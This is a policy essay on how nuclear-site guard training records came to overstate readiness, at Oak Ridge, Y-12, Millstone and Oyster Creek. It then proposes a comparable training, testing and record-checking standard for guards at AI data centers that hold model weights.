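Exercises are rare, so sites rely mostly on paperwork to judge whether their officers are ready. That paperwork can be misleading even when nobody lies. A site may shorten a course but keep its name, or credit officers with the planned hours instead of the hours they spent. Officers may see a test in advance. People also sometimes sign for work they did not do.

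Most of the detailed public evidence comes from DOE's Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, and much of it concerns Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Inspectors often went there because of a complaint or an incident, so their reports cannot show how common the same problems were elsewhere.

### A shorter course under the same name

In November 1999 DOE moved its basic course for security police officers (SPOs) to its school in Albuquerque because training varied too much between sites. In May 2001 the Secretary of Energy let sites teach new recruits locally, provided the sites followed the standard 320-hour curriculum and changed only the parts that did not apply to them.

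According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department's Basic Protective Force Training Program* (2004), all ten sites that ran their own training had departed from the standard. One had cut its core hours by about 40 percent, which would leave roughly 192 of the 320. Only one site taught the shotgun, although several used shotguns for breaching and other purposes. Seven sites had toned down or changed how they taught skills such as handcuffing, hand-to-hand combat and vehicle assaults. At one, trainees practised takedowns in slow motion or with reduced force. At another, they watched instructors handcuff each other but did not practise it themselves.

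Some of these changes were harmless. An officer at a site without batons has little use for a baton class. The change to handcuffing training matters more, because every SPO must be able to restrain a suspect, and GAO had reported in 1990 that some DOE guards could not handcuff properly. An officer who had only watched a demonstration would still be recorded as having completed the basic course.

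Site managers said they made the changes because some material was unsafe or did not apply to their sites. But the Albuquerque school had already analysed the safety risks of every course, and officials described another motive. A contractor's injury count affected its performance rating and therefore its fee, and some sites told instructors to limit the force they used. Training injuries are counted immediately, while poor handcuffing may go unnoticed for years because most SPOs never make an arrest.

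The sites had a better case for dropping rappelling, which was part of the special response team (SRT) course. They all stopped it after a fatal accident in 1995, but the school kept teaching it and trained about 434 officers from 1998. DOE's Office of Security valued it for building teamwork and confidence. If no site needed the skill, DOE should have deleted it from the curriculum, because managers who routinely ignore one requirement will find it easier to ignore others.

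Headquarters did not know how much had changed. Sites did not have to report their departures from the curriculum, and their annual training plans often lacked the detail to show them. DOE's independent inspectors had agreed to check but had not started, because September 11 had added to their workload. The auditors compared courses to identify what sites had left out, but they did not measure how well graduates performed, so they could not show how much skill officers lost.

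DOE's managers generally agreed to review the changes and define which ones needed approval. The Office of Security objected that it already reviewed the curriculum almost continuously. It also thought sites had little need for uniform training in order to lend each other officers, because labour agreements kept unionised officers from filling in elsewhere and anyone who did move would receive local training first. The DOE Office of Inspector General replied that in an emergency, officers might have to transfer before there was time for that training. This reply is convincing because a site is most likely to need another's officers in an emergency.

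### Credit for hours nobody spent

The next inspection began with an allegation that an Oak Ridge officer had received credit for training that never took place. Inspectors randomly selected 21 officers and compared their training records for fiscal year 2004 with payroll and site access records.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Training at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge Reservation* (2005) confirmed the allegation and found a wider problem. SRT members in the sample, who had the hardest job, spent an average of 89 hours on combat refresher training, but their transcripts showed all 154 hours in the approved plan. Other officers averaged 44 of their 66 planned hours, and their transcripts generally showed the hours they had completed.

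Some transcripts were implausible on their face. The inspectors gave three examples of training that SRT members supposedly completed in a single day.

| Courses credited | Hours in the plan | Hours spent |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13.5 | Under 4 |
| 12 | 16.5 | About 5 |
| 12 | 24 | 4.5 |

The contractor, Wackenhut Services, gave DOE the planned SRT hours in its quarterly reports. It also reported meeting every training objective at Y-12 when it assessed its own performance for its award fee.

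Wackenhut replied that it trained officers to a standard and not for a set time, and that the hours in the plan were a goal. It considered the training requirements met if officers passed DOE's minimum qualification tests. DOE's local managers agreed that officers who proved their proficiency early did not need to train for the full allotted time.

This argument has some merit, because a team that masters a drill in two hours may gain little from two more. But then the transcript should show two hours and a test result. The argument also holds only if the tests cover everything in the courses, and a shooting test does not measure how well a team moves through a building. In the same year, DOE's independent inspectors found weak tactical skills among some Oak Ridge officers, and many of the shortened courses were tactical. The missing hours may have contributed to the weakness, although nobody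 showed that they did.

The planned hours were realistic, since officers at another major DOE site with a similar plan spent close to 100 percent of the planned time on training. The Oak Ridge sample included only a tenth of the SRT, but officers travelled to and from training as a shift, so a shortfall for one member probably applied to the others.

Some officers told inspectors that on-the-job trainers occasionally asked whether they needed instruction in a topic. Those who said no could sign the attendance roster and receive credit without being taught or tested. Inspectors also found four forged signatures in the on-the-job training records. They could not identify the forger and referred the matter to investigators.

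Management formally accepted all the findings and recommendations, including one to report actual hours, but disputed much of the reasoning behind them. The DOE Office of Inspector General replied that DOE should either enforce the planned hours or declare them a goal and decide how far a site could depart from them.

### Overtime in place of training

Long hours helped explain why officers missed training. DOE's manual limited officers to 60 hours a week. In May 2002 the department let Oak Ridge raise the limit to 72, on the understanding that the site would hire more officers. In fiscal year 2004, 39 percent of Y-12's SRT members and 28 percent of its other officers still averaged more than 60 hours. Over 40 percent of those officers worked more than 70.

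Until November 2001, officers had exercised at the site under supervision. After that, the contractor paid them to exercise in their own time and trusted them to do it. Inspectors asked ten randomly selected Y-12 officers whether they always completed this training. All ten said no and blamed overtime. The method used earlier for consecutive exercise wins gives an estimate that at least 74 percent of the force sometimes skipped the training.

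An internal analysis showed that the force's aerobic capacity fell by 3.3 percent between 2000 and 2003. Management pointed out that about 98 percent of officers passed the annual fitness test. Both figures can be right, because a small average decline leaves most officers above a fixed pass mark. The pass rate does not show that officers did the exercise they were paid to do.

Management also argued that the union agreement let officers volunteer to work up to 76 hours a week, and Y-12's federal manager blamed rising security requirements and tight budgets. The budget problem was real, but the union agreement is irrelevant to whether officers who work 76 hours are alert.

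The contractor's fee may have made matters worse. In June 2000, the DOE Office of Inspector General found that Oak Ridge's formula made more award fee available for overtime hours than for regular ones, which weakened the contractor's incentive to hire. Other sites also relied on overtime. SecurityInfoWatch's *DOE Audit* describes a later review that found excessive overtime at sites run by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). An NNSA spokesman said that the findings about the Nevada Test Site were "nothing new" and that the agency was already addressing them.

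### An advance copy of the test

At about 11 p.m. on August 29, 2012, a DOE inspector riding in a patrol vehicle at Y-12 noticed a copy of a security knowledge test that officers were due to take the next day. DOE was inspecting the plant because of a break-in a month earlier.

Friedman, then DOE's Inspector General, traced how the test had spread. DOE's inspection office had emailed it to B&W, the plant's operator, so that B&W could check that the questions suited the site. The email was encrypted and went only to "trusted agents", people with permission to see test materials. B&W forwarded it to a manager at the guard contractor, WSI-Oak Ridge, who was not a trusted agent, and he sent it to two officers. By the next day, one of them was telling supervisors about revised "job knowledge questions", which he then emailed to the shift captains. At least two captains passed them on, and a lieutenant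 made copies of the questions and answers for the SPOs.

WSI staff all testified that they had thought the document was a study aid and had not meant to cheat. Its heading identified it as a test, and Friedman did not believe supervisors had overlooked this. In one email, the officer who distributed the questions warned that it "would not be a good idea" for an SPO "to have these in hand during an audit". WSI later gave B&W two copies of that email, one of them without the words about the audit. The officer said he had deleted the words because people might misread them, then changed his mind, but printed the altered version by mistake. Friedman could not determine whether this was an error or a cover-up. WSI fired the officer because it believed he had been less than truthful.

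DOE's inspectors rewrote the test, so the leak did not produce any false scores. If they had used the original, scores could have overstated what officers knew, even if some officers might have learned useful facts while memorising the answers. A test is supposed to sample a larger body of knowledge. If 50 questions represent 500 things an officer should know, someone who has memorised only those 50 answers would score 100 percent while knowing a tenth of the material.

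The contractor saw the test because federal staff did not review it themselves. The federal security official at Y-12 told investigators that commenting on it was not his role, and the inspection office said its counterparts at many sites lacked the necessary knowledge. A senior B&W official said he had handled test materials the same way at another site, so leaks may have gone unnoticed there. Nine years after two Y-12 defenders saw exercise scenarios in advance, DOE's order on trusted agents still mentioned exercises but not written tests.

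NNSA denied that its system for overseeing contractors had contributed to the leak and blamed a contractor official for abusing the trusted agent role, but it agreed to help protect future tests. The inspection office started using emails that recipients could not forward and promised clearer instructions. NNSA's explanation is incomplete, because the official could not have leaked the test if federal staff had been able to check it.

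### Armourers who falsified records

Two public enforcement cases at plants licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) involve weapons records. In one, a contract security officer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut worked as an armourer, maintaining and test-firing the guards' guns. NRC investigators found numerous discrepancies in records from January 2015 to June 2016. The armourer had recorded test-firing, cleaning or maintenance on some dates when absent from work. The NRC concluded that the falsification was deliberate.

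The guard company, G4S, said it had completed the necessary corrective actions and training, according to The Day's *Millstone performs NRC-ordered weapons checks*. The NRC also ordered Dominion, the plant's owner, to review how it staffed the armourer's job, how it tracked its weapons and how supervisors verified the maintenance.

The other case arose at Oyster Creek, a closed plant in New Jersey. A training superintendent who also served as armourer deliberately skipped firearms maintenance and falsified the records, according to an order from the NRC (2022). The skipped work included annual inspections of the response unit's rifles, according to an account on the website of TMIA, a nuclear watchdog group. In a mediated settlement in October 2021, the owner, Holtec, agreed to make its corporate security director a standalone position, bring in outside experts to assess security at its closed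 plants, and provide more training.

Neither case concerned an officer's own training or fitness record, but both matter for qualification because a good rifle score is of little use if the rifle fails in an attack. The Oyster Creek case also shows the danger of letting one person do the work, record it and supervise others.

Attendance data exposed false entries at both Millstone and Oak Ridge. A site could run the same check automatically every month by comparing training and maintenance records with gate and payroll logs. Routine NRC inspections rely heavily on plans and training records, so false entries that agreed with each other could easily go unnoticed. Outsiders cannot easily judge how often this happens now, because the NRC does not make the details of its security findings public.

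### What officers said about their training

In 2002, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, interviewed more than 20 guards at 13 nuclear plants. Industry executives had said that guards received 270 hours of training before starting work, then 90 hours a year to requalify with their weapons and 30 hours of tactical exercises. But most of the guards said they trained with their weapons only once a year, for two or three hours, according to POGO's *Nuclear Power Plant Security*. Most of them had never practised on a moving target, and some worked six 12-hour shifts in a row.

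Several of these guards had contacted POGO after hearing about its work on weapons sites, Brian said in *Championing Responsible National Security Policy*, a speech to an NRC conference. People with complaints are more likely to come forward, so the guards were not a random sample, and the interviews cannot show what share of all guards had so little training. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected that the sample was too small. POGO later raised its total to more than 150 guards at over 30 plants, which largely answers that objection but does not remove the bias towards people with complaints.

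Other guards may have had complaints but kept quiet. Guards told Police1, a police news site, that anyone who complained about exhausting schedules risked dismissal or a psychiatric evaluation.

The NRC partly corroborated POGO's findings. Meserve (2003), then the agency's chairman, told a member of Congress that its regional offices had received similar allegations about several plants. He described the existing training rules as "quite rigorous and specific" and said that many plants let guards practise on the range throughout the year. But he did not confirm the industry's figures for training hours, and he acknowledged that the staff was working on better training requirements, three months before the agency ordered new ones. These allegations are weaker evidence than findings, and some may have come from the guards who spoke to POGO, but the NRC evidently did not think the old rules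 were good enough.

GAO chose its interviewees more carefully for a July 2005 report on five DOE sites outside the weapons programme. It interviewed 105 officers, about a tenth of the total. It grouped officers by position, rank and length of service and used random numbers to choose among those available. The guard contractors reported who was available and learned the names of those chosen before GAO arrived, so a contractor could have kept a critic away or coached someone. The results do not cover weapons sites such as Y-12, and GAO did not project them to the whole force.

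Sixty-five of the officers rated their force's readiness as high, and only 16 rated it as low. Yet 43 said they had too little firearms training, including 13 who fired only when they had to qualify. Forty-two, including 16 SRT members, complained of a lack of tactical training. Of the 84 who had taken part in a force-on-force exercise, 38 thought it unrealistic.

GAO also checked the officers' records, which showed that only 79 of the 105 had demonstrated proficiency with their rifles every six months, as required. Eleven of the other 26 worked at one site, where an accidental shooting had closed the range. GAO still concluded that the sites generally complied with the firearms standard, although only 75 percent of the officers had met this requirement.

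One fitness record listed an officer as having passed even though the officer's running time was too slow, and the site could not explain the discrepancy. This shows why a record should include the actual time or score, since GAO could not have found the error if the record had said only "pass." One case among 105 is not evidence of widespread falsification.

DOE did not require sites to track which officers took part in force-on-force exercises, so there were often no participation records to check. A 2004 DOE review estimated that the average officer took part only once every four to six years. Officers could therefore meet every requirement, with accurate records, and still get very little practice against an opponent. DOE accepted GAO's recommendations to require individual participation and track it.

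### The break-in at Y-12

In 2012, Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security, and NNSA officials considered it one of their stronger performers. The officials' quarterly reports relied on the contractors' self-assessments.

Early on July 28, 2012, three peace activists cut through three fences and reached the building where Y-12 stores highly enriched uranium. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) describes how the guards responded. Several alarms went off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to the scene. An officer inside the building searched the area with a movable camera, although site rules did not allow using it for this purpose. The camera showed the trespassers, but the officer missed them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Officers heard the activists hammering on the wall and assumed they were maintenance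 workers.

The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle briefly, answering a supervisor's call. He told inspectors he did not notice the activists until they walked up and surrendered. According to the inspectors, he did not draw his weapon or guard it against being grabbed, and he let the activists take things out of their backpacks. When his supervisor asked him to provide cover, he kept looking elsewhere.

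The contractor fired the officer, Kirk Garland, who had worked at DOE weapons sites for 30 years. POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* gives his side. Garland did not recall turning his back on the activists, and one of them, an 82-year-old nun named Megan Rice, said he had never taken his eyes off them. Her account contradicts the inspectors on that point but does not address their other criticisms. POGO was right, though, that Garland did not cause the larger failure, since the activists had already reached the building when he arrived.

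### Broken cameras, false alarms and training

Faulty equipment explains much of the delay in detecting the activists. A fixed camera covering their entry point had been out of service for about six months. A second security feature was broken, and inspectors thought it would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone. Y-12 had not classed its cameras as critical, so repairs could wait. Federal officials knew about the backlog but believed they could not intervene as long as the contractor took temporary measures, such as sending officers to check alarms in person.

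But broken equipment does not explain why the guards misread the alarms that still worked, the picture of the intruders and the sound of hammering.

A senior NNSA official told inspectors that frequent false alarms, combined with too much reliance on temporary measures, may have made the guards complacent. The hammering was also ambiguous because, officers said, maintenance crews often turned up at night without warning. NNSA questioned this. The plant's shift office said that crews did work early in the morning, but that the guard contractor took part in approving the work. Inspectors could not reconcile the accounts.

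The evidence about training is mixed. Guard force officials wrongly believed that officers could use movable cameras to assess alarms, so the officer who did so was probably doing what the force had taught. Garland's reported mistakes involved basic skills, such as controlling suspects and protecting his weapon, but the inspectors did not trace them to a missed or shortened course. None of the inspectors' eight recommendations called for retraining officers. The training shortfall at Oak Ridge in 2004 is too old to explain what one officer did in 2012.

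NNSA accepted the recommendations and began a review of physical security at all its sites. Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within 24 hours and started repairs. NNSA also noted that a May 2012 assessment had predicted a high probability of detecting intruders. That assessment covered only the alarm system, as the inspectors pointed out in reply, so it could not show whether officers would respond properly to an alarm.

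When Y-12 resumed operations two and a half weeks after the break-in, NNSA cited security improvements and completed training. POGO doubted that a few days of training were enough. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* quotes a later Inspector General's report that Y-12 had spent over $50 million on upgrades without meeting NNSA's requirement to integrate the site's security systems.

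Classroom training does little to counter the effect of frequent false alarms on officers. A hypothetical officer who handles ten false alarms a shift and works 150 shifts a year would handle 15,000 over ten years, possibly without encountering one intruder. An officer who assumed that every alarm was false would be right every time until a real intrusion like the one on July 28.

Fifteen surprise tests a year would change that experience, because about one alarm in a hundred would then give the officer something to find. The site should use a dummy or a recorded image, because armed officers might shoot a volunteer. The site would also learn how officers respond when they do not know that anyone is checking, which attendance rosters do not record.

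## What a comparable standard for guards at AI facilities would involve

Guards at AI data centers have no equivalent of the nuclear training rules. State licensing law sets a minimum for armed guards, and the operator decides what else its guards need to learn. The buildings hold costly chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. Some also hold model weights, the numbers an AI system learns during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the system without its owner's restrictions.

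### What armed guards must learn today

Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, requires 50 hours of training for an armed security officer. The Virginia Administrative Code divides these hours into 18 on core subjects, 8 on arrest authority and 24 on handguns. A guard who will also carry a shotgun needs three more hours. The handgun course includes exercises in deciding whether to shoot, but the code sets no minimum length for the range qualification that follows.

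The Texas Occupations Code's *Training Programs* sets a minimum of 30 hours of training for armed guards, while the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Training and Continuing Education* lists a course of at least 45. As of June 2023, the state had approved shooting courses only for handguns and shotguns, according to the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Carrying of Rifles by Commissioned Security or Personal Protection Officers* (2023). Guards could carry only the types of gun that the state recognised, which did not include rifles, so a nuclear-style standard that called for rifles would have needed a change in state rules.

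New officers at the Pantex weapons plant complete more than 300 hours of training, about six times Virginia's minimum for armed guards. Much of the difference is reasonable, because most armed guards will never face a trained assault team. But Virginia's minimum is the same for a guard at a jewellery shop as for one at a building full of AI chips.

Covert tests at federal buildings give some evidence of how guards perform on ordinary shifts. The Federal Protective Service oversees about 13,000 contract guards who screen visitors. In 27 tests, GAO investigators tried to get past them with a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife in a bag. The guards found the item in 14 of the tests, according to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025). With so few tests, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 71 percent, but GAO found similar results in the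 Federal Protective Service's own covert tests. GAO also reported that the service spent $1.7 billion on contract guards in fiscal year 2024, yet its new system for tracking their qualifications did not work well enough to replace paper records.

In September 2025 the House of Representatives voted 402–0 for a bill that would make guard companies retrain guards who fail a covert test (Government Executive, 2025). GAO investigators have since gotten into nonpublic areas at 8 of the 16 Department of Veterans Affairs medical facilities they tested (Government Executive, 2026). The department relies mainly on its own police and has only about 800 contract guards, so contracting alone does not explain weak results. Hospitals are harder to close off than data centers, but covert tests measure whether guards notice that something is wrong, which training hours do not.

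### What AI security proposals ask of guards

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, drew on interviews with 31 experts and describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each with more guarding than the last. SL3 is meant to protect against organised criminals and disloyal employees. It calls for at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every route from a public area to the servers. Staff also sweep the premises for intruders about once an hour and for unauthorised devices about once a month. SL5 is meant to protect against the most capable states' top-priority operations. RAND's summary tables for SL3 to SL5 include no training, shooting or fitness standard for the guards.

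*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft standard for the top level, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It requires double-door entry chambers that stop one person from following another inside. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present in protected areas, and one of them must continuously escort anyone without that clearance, including vendors. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its sensitive material. The sections on physical and personnel security specify how to vet staff but not how to train guards.

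The escort rule could also hinder an alarm response because it makes no exception for guards. Read literally, it would require a guard without the highest clearance to wait for an escort before chasing an intruder into a server hall. The task force should add an emergency exception or require responders to hold the clearance.

Other recent work concentrates on computers and buildings. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that companies could use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running trained models, if they accepted limits such as restricted physical access. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, by Guo and Tomlinson (2026) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building and its personnel to a related initiative. The Security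 Industry Association (2026), a trade body, has published general principles for data centers and plans more detailed guidance on physical security. Both the related initiative and the planned guidance could still include guard training.

### Recent attacks on data centers

Until recently, data center operators had little experience of violent attack. The Uptime Institute (2023), which collects their incident reports, had recorded no outages caused by sabotage in 27 years. Lesser incidents were more common. A companion report from the Uptime Institute (2023) found that between 2012 and 2017, about one in five data centers experienced an attempt to get onto the site, and one in ten experienced an attempted perimeter breach.

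Data centers have since become targets in war. Drones hit Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026 and caused temporary outages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). In October, drone strikes reportedly damaged three data centers belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex (Ofonagoro, *Drone Strikes Hit Three Yandex Data Centers, Disrupting Digital Services*, 2026). Hall's *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (2026) describes attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war.

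Better-trained guards would not have stopped the drones. They could help evacuate the building, guide firefighters and keep looters out, but defending against drones is the military's job. The strikes show that states now consider data centers worth attacking, but this is only indirect evidence that a ground assault is likely.

Guards have a better chance against people who arrive on foot. On September 23, 2026, arsonists attacked a ground station for the Starlink satellite network in Poland, and Turkish police later arrested 85 people, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*. Data centers, like ground stations, depend on equipment that can burn. RAND cites a 2007 case in which thieves broke into a data facility in Chicago, incapacitated the guard and stole servers. It was the fourth break-in there in two years.

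### What carries over from nuclear sites

A thief has to carry nuclear material away, so officers who catch the thief can recover it. DOE keeps special response teams largely for this purpose. A thief who steals model weights can copy them to a computer elsewhere, and recovering the original drive would not undo the theft. Pursuit still makes sense for stolen chips, and for stolen weights in the first few minutes, when the thief may have the only stolen copy. But a data center would gain more from detecting an intruder early than from training a team to retake the building.

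Early warning also gives staff time to make the weights useless to a thief. RAND calls for encryption of stored weights even at SL1, its lowest level, and for stronger encryption from SL2 up. If engineers shut down the machines and withdraw the decryption keys before a thief reaches the drives, any stolen drives will be unreadable, so the guards have to delay the thief only until the engineers finish.

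Better network security could make physical theft more attractive. In one of RAND's examples, a server releases no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, so a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to leak out. An attacker facing such a limit might prefer to bribe a technician or break in.

Hardware sabotage is the threat most like the one reactor guards face, because encryption cannot protect a transformer or a cooling pump. Planners could adapt the target sets used at reactors by listing the smallest combinations of equipment whose loss would stop essential work. For example, if a hall has three cooling units and needs two, any two form a target set. Guards can then concentrate on the places where an attacker could quickly destroy a complete set.

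Wrecking an AI facility's cooling system usually loses the operator money and computing time, while damaging a reactor core can contaminate the surrounding area. This difference weakens the case for deadly force, which state law generally restricts when only property is at stake. An AI facility should therefore not copy the nuclear rules on when to shoot, and it needs fewer armed posts.

### Building the standard

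The nuclear rules suggest a sequence of steps, each dependent on the one before. The middle column of this table lists what existing AI proposals contain. The right-hand column is extrapolated from nuclear practice, as are the details that follow, except those with a cited source.

| Step | Existing AI proposals | Extrapolation from nuclear practice |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Attackers defined mainly by their ability to steal weights | A separate official threat for guards |
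| Roles | Escorts with the highest clearance | Mostly unarmed posts and a few armed responders |
| Task list | Sweeps, escorts, access checks | A list for each post, including tampering and shutdowns |
| Tests | None for guards | Tests of detection, judgement and response time |
| Intervals | Staff rescreening every 13 to 18 months | Skill tests at least once a year, and after major hardware changes |
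| Exercises | Physical penetration tests | Outside attackers and outside scoring |
| Records | Access logs | Actual scores and times, checked against those logs |

The SL5 adversary is of little use for planning a guard force because most of the people involved would never approach the building. Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation comparable to 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion. Private guards also cannot fight an army. RAND includes military takeover in its list of attacks and gives the example of Myanmar, where soldiers broke into data centers during the 2021 coup. The NRC exempts reactor licensees from having to defend against enemies of the United States.

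A threat definition for guards could cover a trespasser with tools, a worker who uses legitimate access to plant a device, and a small armed team that wants to destroy equipment. A government body should set the attackers' numbers and weapons, because an operator that set them itself could save money by assuming weak attackers.

A site would define guard roles according to the threat it faces. Most officers would control access, watch alarms or escort visitors, and would not need guns. A few mobile responders would be armed if the site could not rely on the police to arrive in time. Each role would have its own fitness standard, as DOE's grades do. Guards are also potential insider threats, so a site should give the highest clearance only to those whose posts need it.

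The task list would contain several jobs that reactor rules barely cover, the first of which is spotting tampering. A guard can compare a rack with a reference photograph, check the numbers on its seals, and count the parts a technician takes in and out without understanding chips. In one case RAND cites, thieves posing as overnight janitors at a London bank installed devices that recorded what staff typed. In another, the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme, a mechanic allegedly carried the malware in on a USB device.

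A technician's escort has to know what the work order allows and be willing to stop a friendly, hurried expert who opens the wrong cabinet. That takes a different kind of confidence from confronting an intruder. Engineers would understand the work better, but guards may find it easier to interrupt someone. A site could pair a guard with an engineer, which would also satisfy the two-person rule if both held the required clearance.

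Guards also have to work with the people who can shut systems down, so they need to know whom to call, what to report, and which doors and lights will still work after a shutdown. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. A site should decide in advance how to weigh that cost and let the engineer on shift act on a confirmed intrusion without finding an executive first. Guards should also check unusual orders through a second channel, since AI can now imitate a manager's voice.

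Outside the building, guards can look for people who are studying the site. The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) advises data centers to disrupt this hostile reconnaissance, because attackers usually plan carefully. Training should also cover restraint, since taking photographs from a public road is generally legal and a guard who records and reports it will usually do more good than one who starts an argument.

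### Testing whether guards notice

A detection test is easy to design. An examiner could plant ten faults among a large number of untouched racks and require the guard to find eight. A guard who has a 50 percent chance of finding each fault, close to the rate in GAO's bag tests, would pass about 5 percent of the time, while a guard with a 90 percent chance would pass about 93 percent of the time. The examiner would also need to penalise false reports, or a guard could pass by reporting every rack.

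The guards' detection rate also affects how long a hidden device stays in place. If guards sweep every 30 days and each sweep has a 50 percent chance of finding the device, one planted at a random time would stay in place for 45 days on average, including 15 days before the first sweep. Doubling the number of sweeps would cut that average to about 23 days. Raising the detection rate to 90 percent would cut it to about 18 days without any extra sweeps. These figures assume that the result of each sweep is independent of the others, but the same guards might miss a well-hidden device every time, so sites should rotate the people who search.

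Armed responders would need shooting tests with a minimum score at every stage, a limit on retakes, and scenarios in which the right decision is to hold fire. Their fitness test should be a timed run over the site's own response route in full equipment. A good starting schedule would be DOE's six-month interval for firearms tests, a joint shutdown drill every quarter, and covert detection tests throughout the year. The rescreening that Thiergart and colleagues propose, at the intervals in the table, checks whether people remain trustworthy, but a trustworthy guard can still be out of practice, especially after the operator installs a new generation of machines.

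RAND already calls for physical penetration tests at SL3, in which testers try to get in. At a site with armed guards, surprise tests should use planted objects or approach only unarmed posts. Full mock attacks should use attackers who work for neither the operator nor its guard contractor, as at nuclear sites. Engineers should also take part, but they can practise the shutdown on a spare machine so that the exercise does not interrupt a training run.

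Data centers have an advantage in keeping honest records. RAND wants SL4 sites to log all access meticulously, which would make it easy to run the automatic checks of training records suggested earlier for nuclear sites. An operator should set up these checks before it hires most of its guards, since the Federal Protective Service is still struggling to replace its paper files.

### A worked example on an 800-metre campus

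Suppose a campus is 800 metres across, with its only response post at one end and a server building at the other. An officer running at the pace of DOE's basic standard, half a mile in 4 minutes 40 seconds, would cross it in about 4 minutes 38 seconds. AI servers have to hold model weights while operating, so they probably fall under the 5-minute limit for responding to an alarm that Thiergart and colleagues set for material outside locked containers. The run would leave about 22 seconds to check the alarm, send the officer and open the doors.

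Even a 5-minute response could be too slow. In this example, an intruder trips a sensor at the fence, then takes 30 seconds to reach the building, 90 seconds to force a door and 30 seconds to reach the cooling equipment. An officer therefore has 2 minutes 30 seconds to get there. The alarm operator takes 45 seconds to check the camera and send an officer, who spends 30 seconds getting through the doors and 4 minutes 38 seconds running. The full response takes 5 minutes 53 seconds, so the officer arrives 3 minutes 23 seconds too late.

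The maximum workable distance from the post is the officer's speed multiplied by the time left for running. The speed is 2.87 metres a second, and the time left is the intruder's total delay minus 75 seconds for the alarm check and the doors. The last column assumes that equipment adds 25 percent to the running time, as in the earlier example of a 60-kilogram officer carrying 15 kilograms.

| Intruder's delay after the first alarm | Farthest post, without equipment | Farthest post, with equipment |
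|---|---|---|
| 2 min 30 s | 215 m | 170 m |
| 4 min | 475 m | 380 m |
| 5 min | 645 m | 515 m |
| 6 min | 820 m | 655 m |

The site could therefore add barriers or move the post. An added barrier gives the guards more time only if the intruder reaches it after setting off the first sensor. A second post would have to be staffed 168 hours a week, which takes at least 4.2 full-time officers before allowing for leave and training. An officer driving at 30 kilometres an hour would cover the distance in 96 seconds but still arrive 21 seconds late.

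If the intruder wants to steal the weights, the site may not need an officer to arrive before the intruder does. Engineers who could shut down the machines and withdraw the keys within 60 seconds of the operator's call would finish within 105 seconds of the alarm, at least 45 seconds before the intruder reached the machines. These steps would not protect the cooling equipment. A campus could therefore be well protected against theft but badly exposed to sabotage, and a standard with one response time for both would not account for this.

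The figures also apply only if one officer is enough. Against a small armed team, the relevant response time is that of the last officer the plan depends on, and the first to arrive should probably wait behind cover for the others.

### Remote theft is likelier

Critics could reasonably argue that a spy who can steal weights over a network has no reason to break into the facility. To prevent theft, a company with weak network security should fix that before it trains a guard force. The Uptime Institute's long record without sabotage also supports caution about spending.

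But RAND warns that investing more against one kind of attack does not make up for gaps in defenses against another. The Foundation for American Innovation also considers physical weaknesses more important when the attacker is a state. Physical protection often accounts for 5 percent or less of the budget for building a data center, wrote Dunton (2025) for the Security Industry Association, whose members would profit from a larger share.

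The objection is a good reason to limit the full standard to a few sites, such as those that hold the weights of the most capable models and those whose loss would interrupt essential services. An ordinary data center could adopt the detection tests without the armed responders.

### Armed guards could endanger staff

A gun on site creates a small daily risk in return for protection against an attack that may never come. An officer could fire by accident or mistake an engineer for an intruder during a night alarm. Public anger over data centers adds to the danger. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described arrests of residents at public meetings and threats against local officials. In Indianapolis, someone shot at the home of an official who had backed a data center, according to Bloomberg Government. Protesters are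 likely to come to the gates, and shooting one would be far worse than letting a trespasser reach the car park.

Better training reduces these risks but cannot remove them, so a site should have to justify each armed post. A simple test is whether its barriers can delay intruders until the police arrive. If the barriers hold for 15 minutes after an alarm and the police reliably arrive in 10, armed guards add little. If the police need 25 minutes, the site has to cover the other 10, and stronger barriers may still be a safer way to do that than armed guards. The operator should measure police response times in drills, because officers on other calls may take longer than promised. Where a site does need armed responders, it should keep them away from gates and server halls until there is an alarm.

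### Who could enforce it

No federal agency licenses AI data centers as the NRC licenses reactors. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, a company's own security chief or site security manager would certify the site. They list the value of this self-certification as an open question. The nuclear record, including the inflated training hours at Oak Ridge, gives good reason to doubt it.

Interest in regulation is growing. In *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, Rajic (2026) urged policymakers to consider protecting the physical infrastructure of data centers. Licensing facilities would be the strongest option, because a licence could cover every site above a certain size or capability and give inspectors a right of entry. But it would require a new law and an agency whose staff understand both guards and computers. States could act sooner by adding a special qualification to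 the guard licences they already issue, although they would probably not run mock attacks.

A government department that buys computing from a data center could set a standard by contract, without new legislation. It could require trained guards, unannounced tests and access to the records, and withhold payment if the operator fell short. Large private customers could do the same. But a contract protects only the sites that want the customer's business. The Federal Protective Service's experience shows that paying for guards does not guarantee their performance, so the buyer has to test them.

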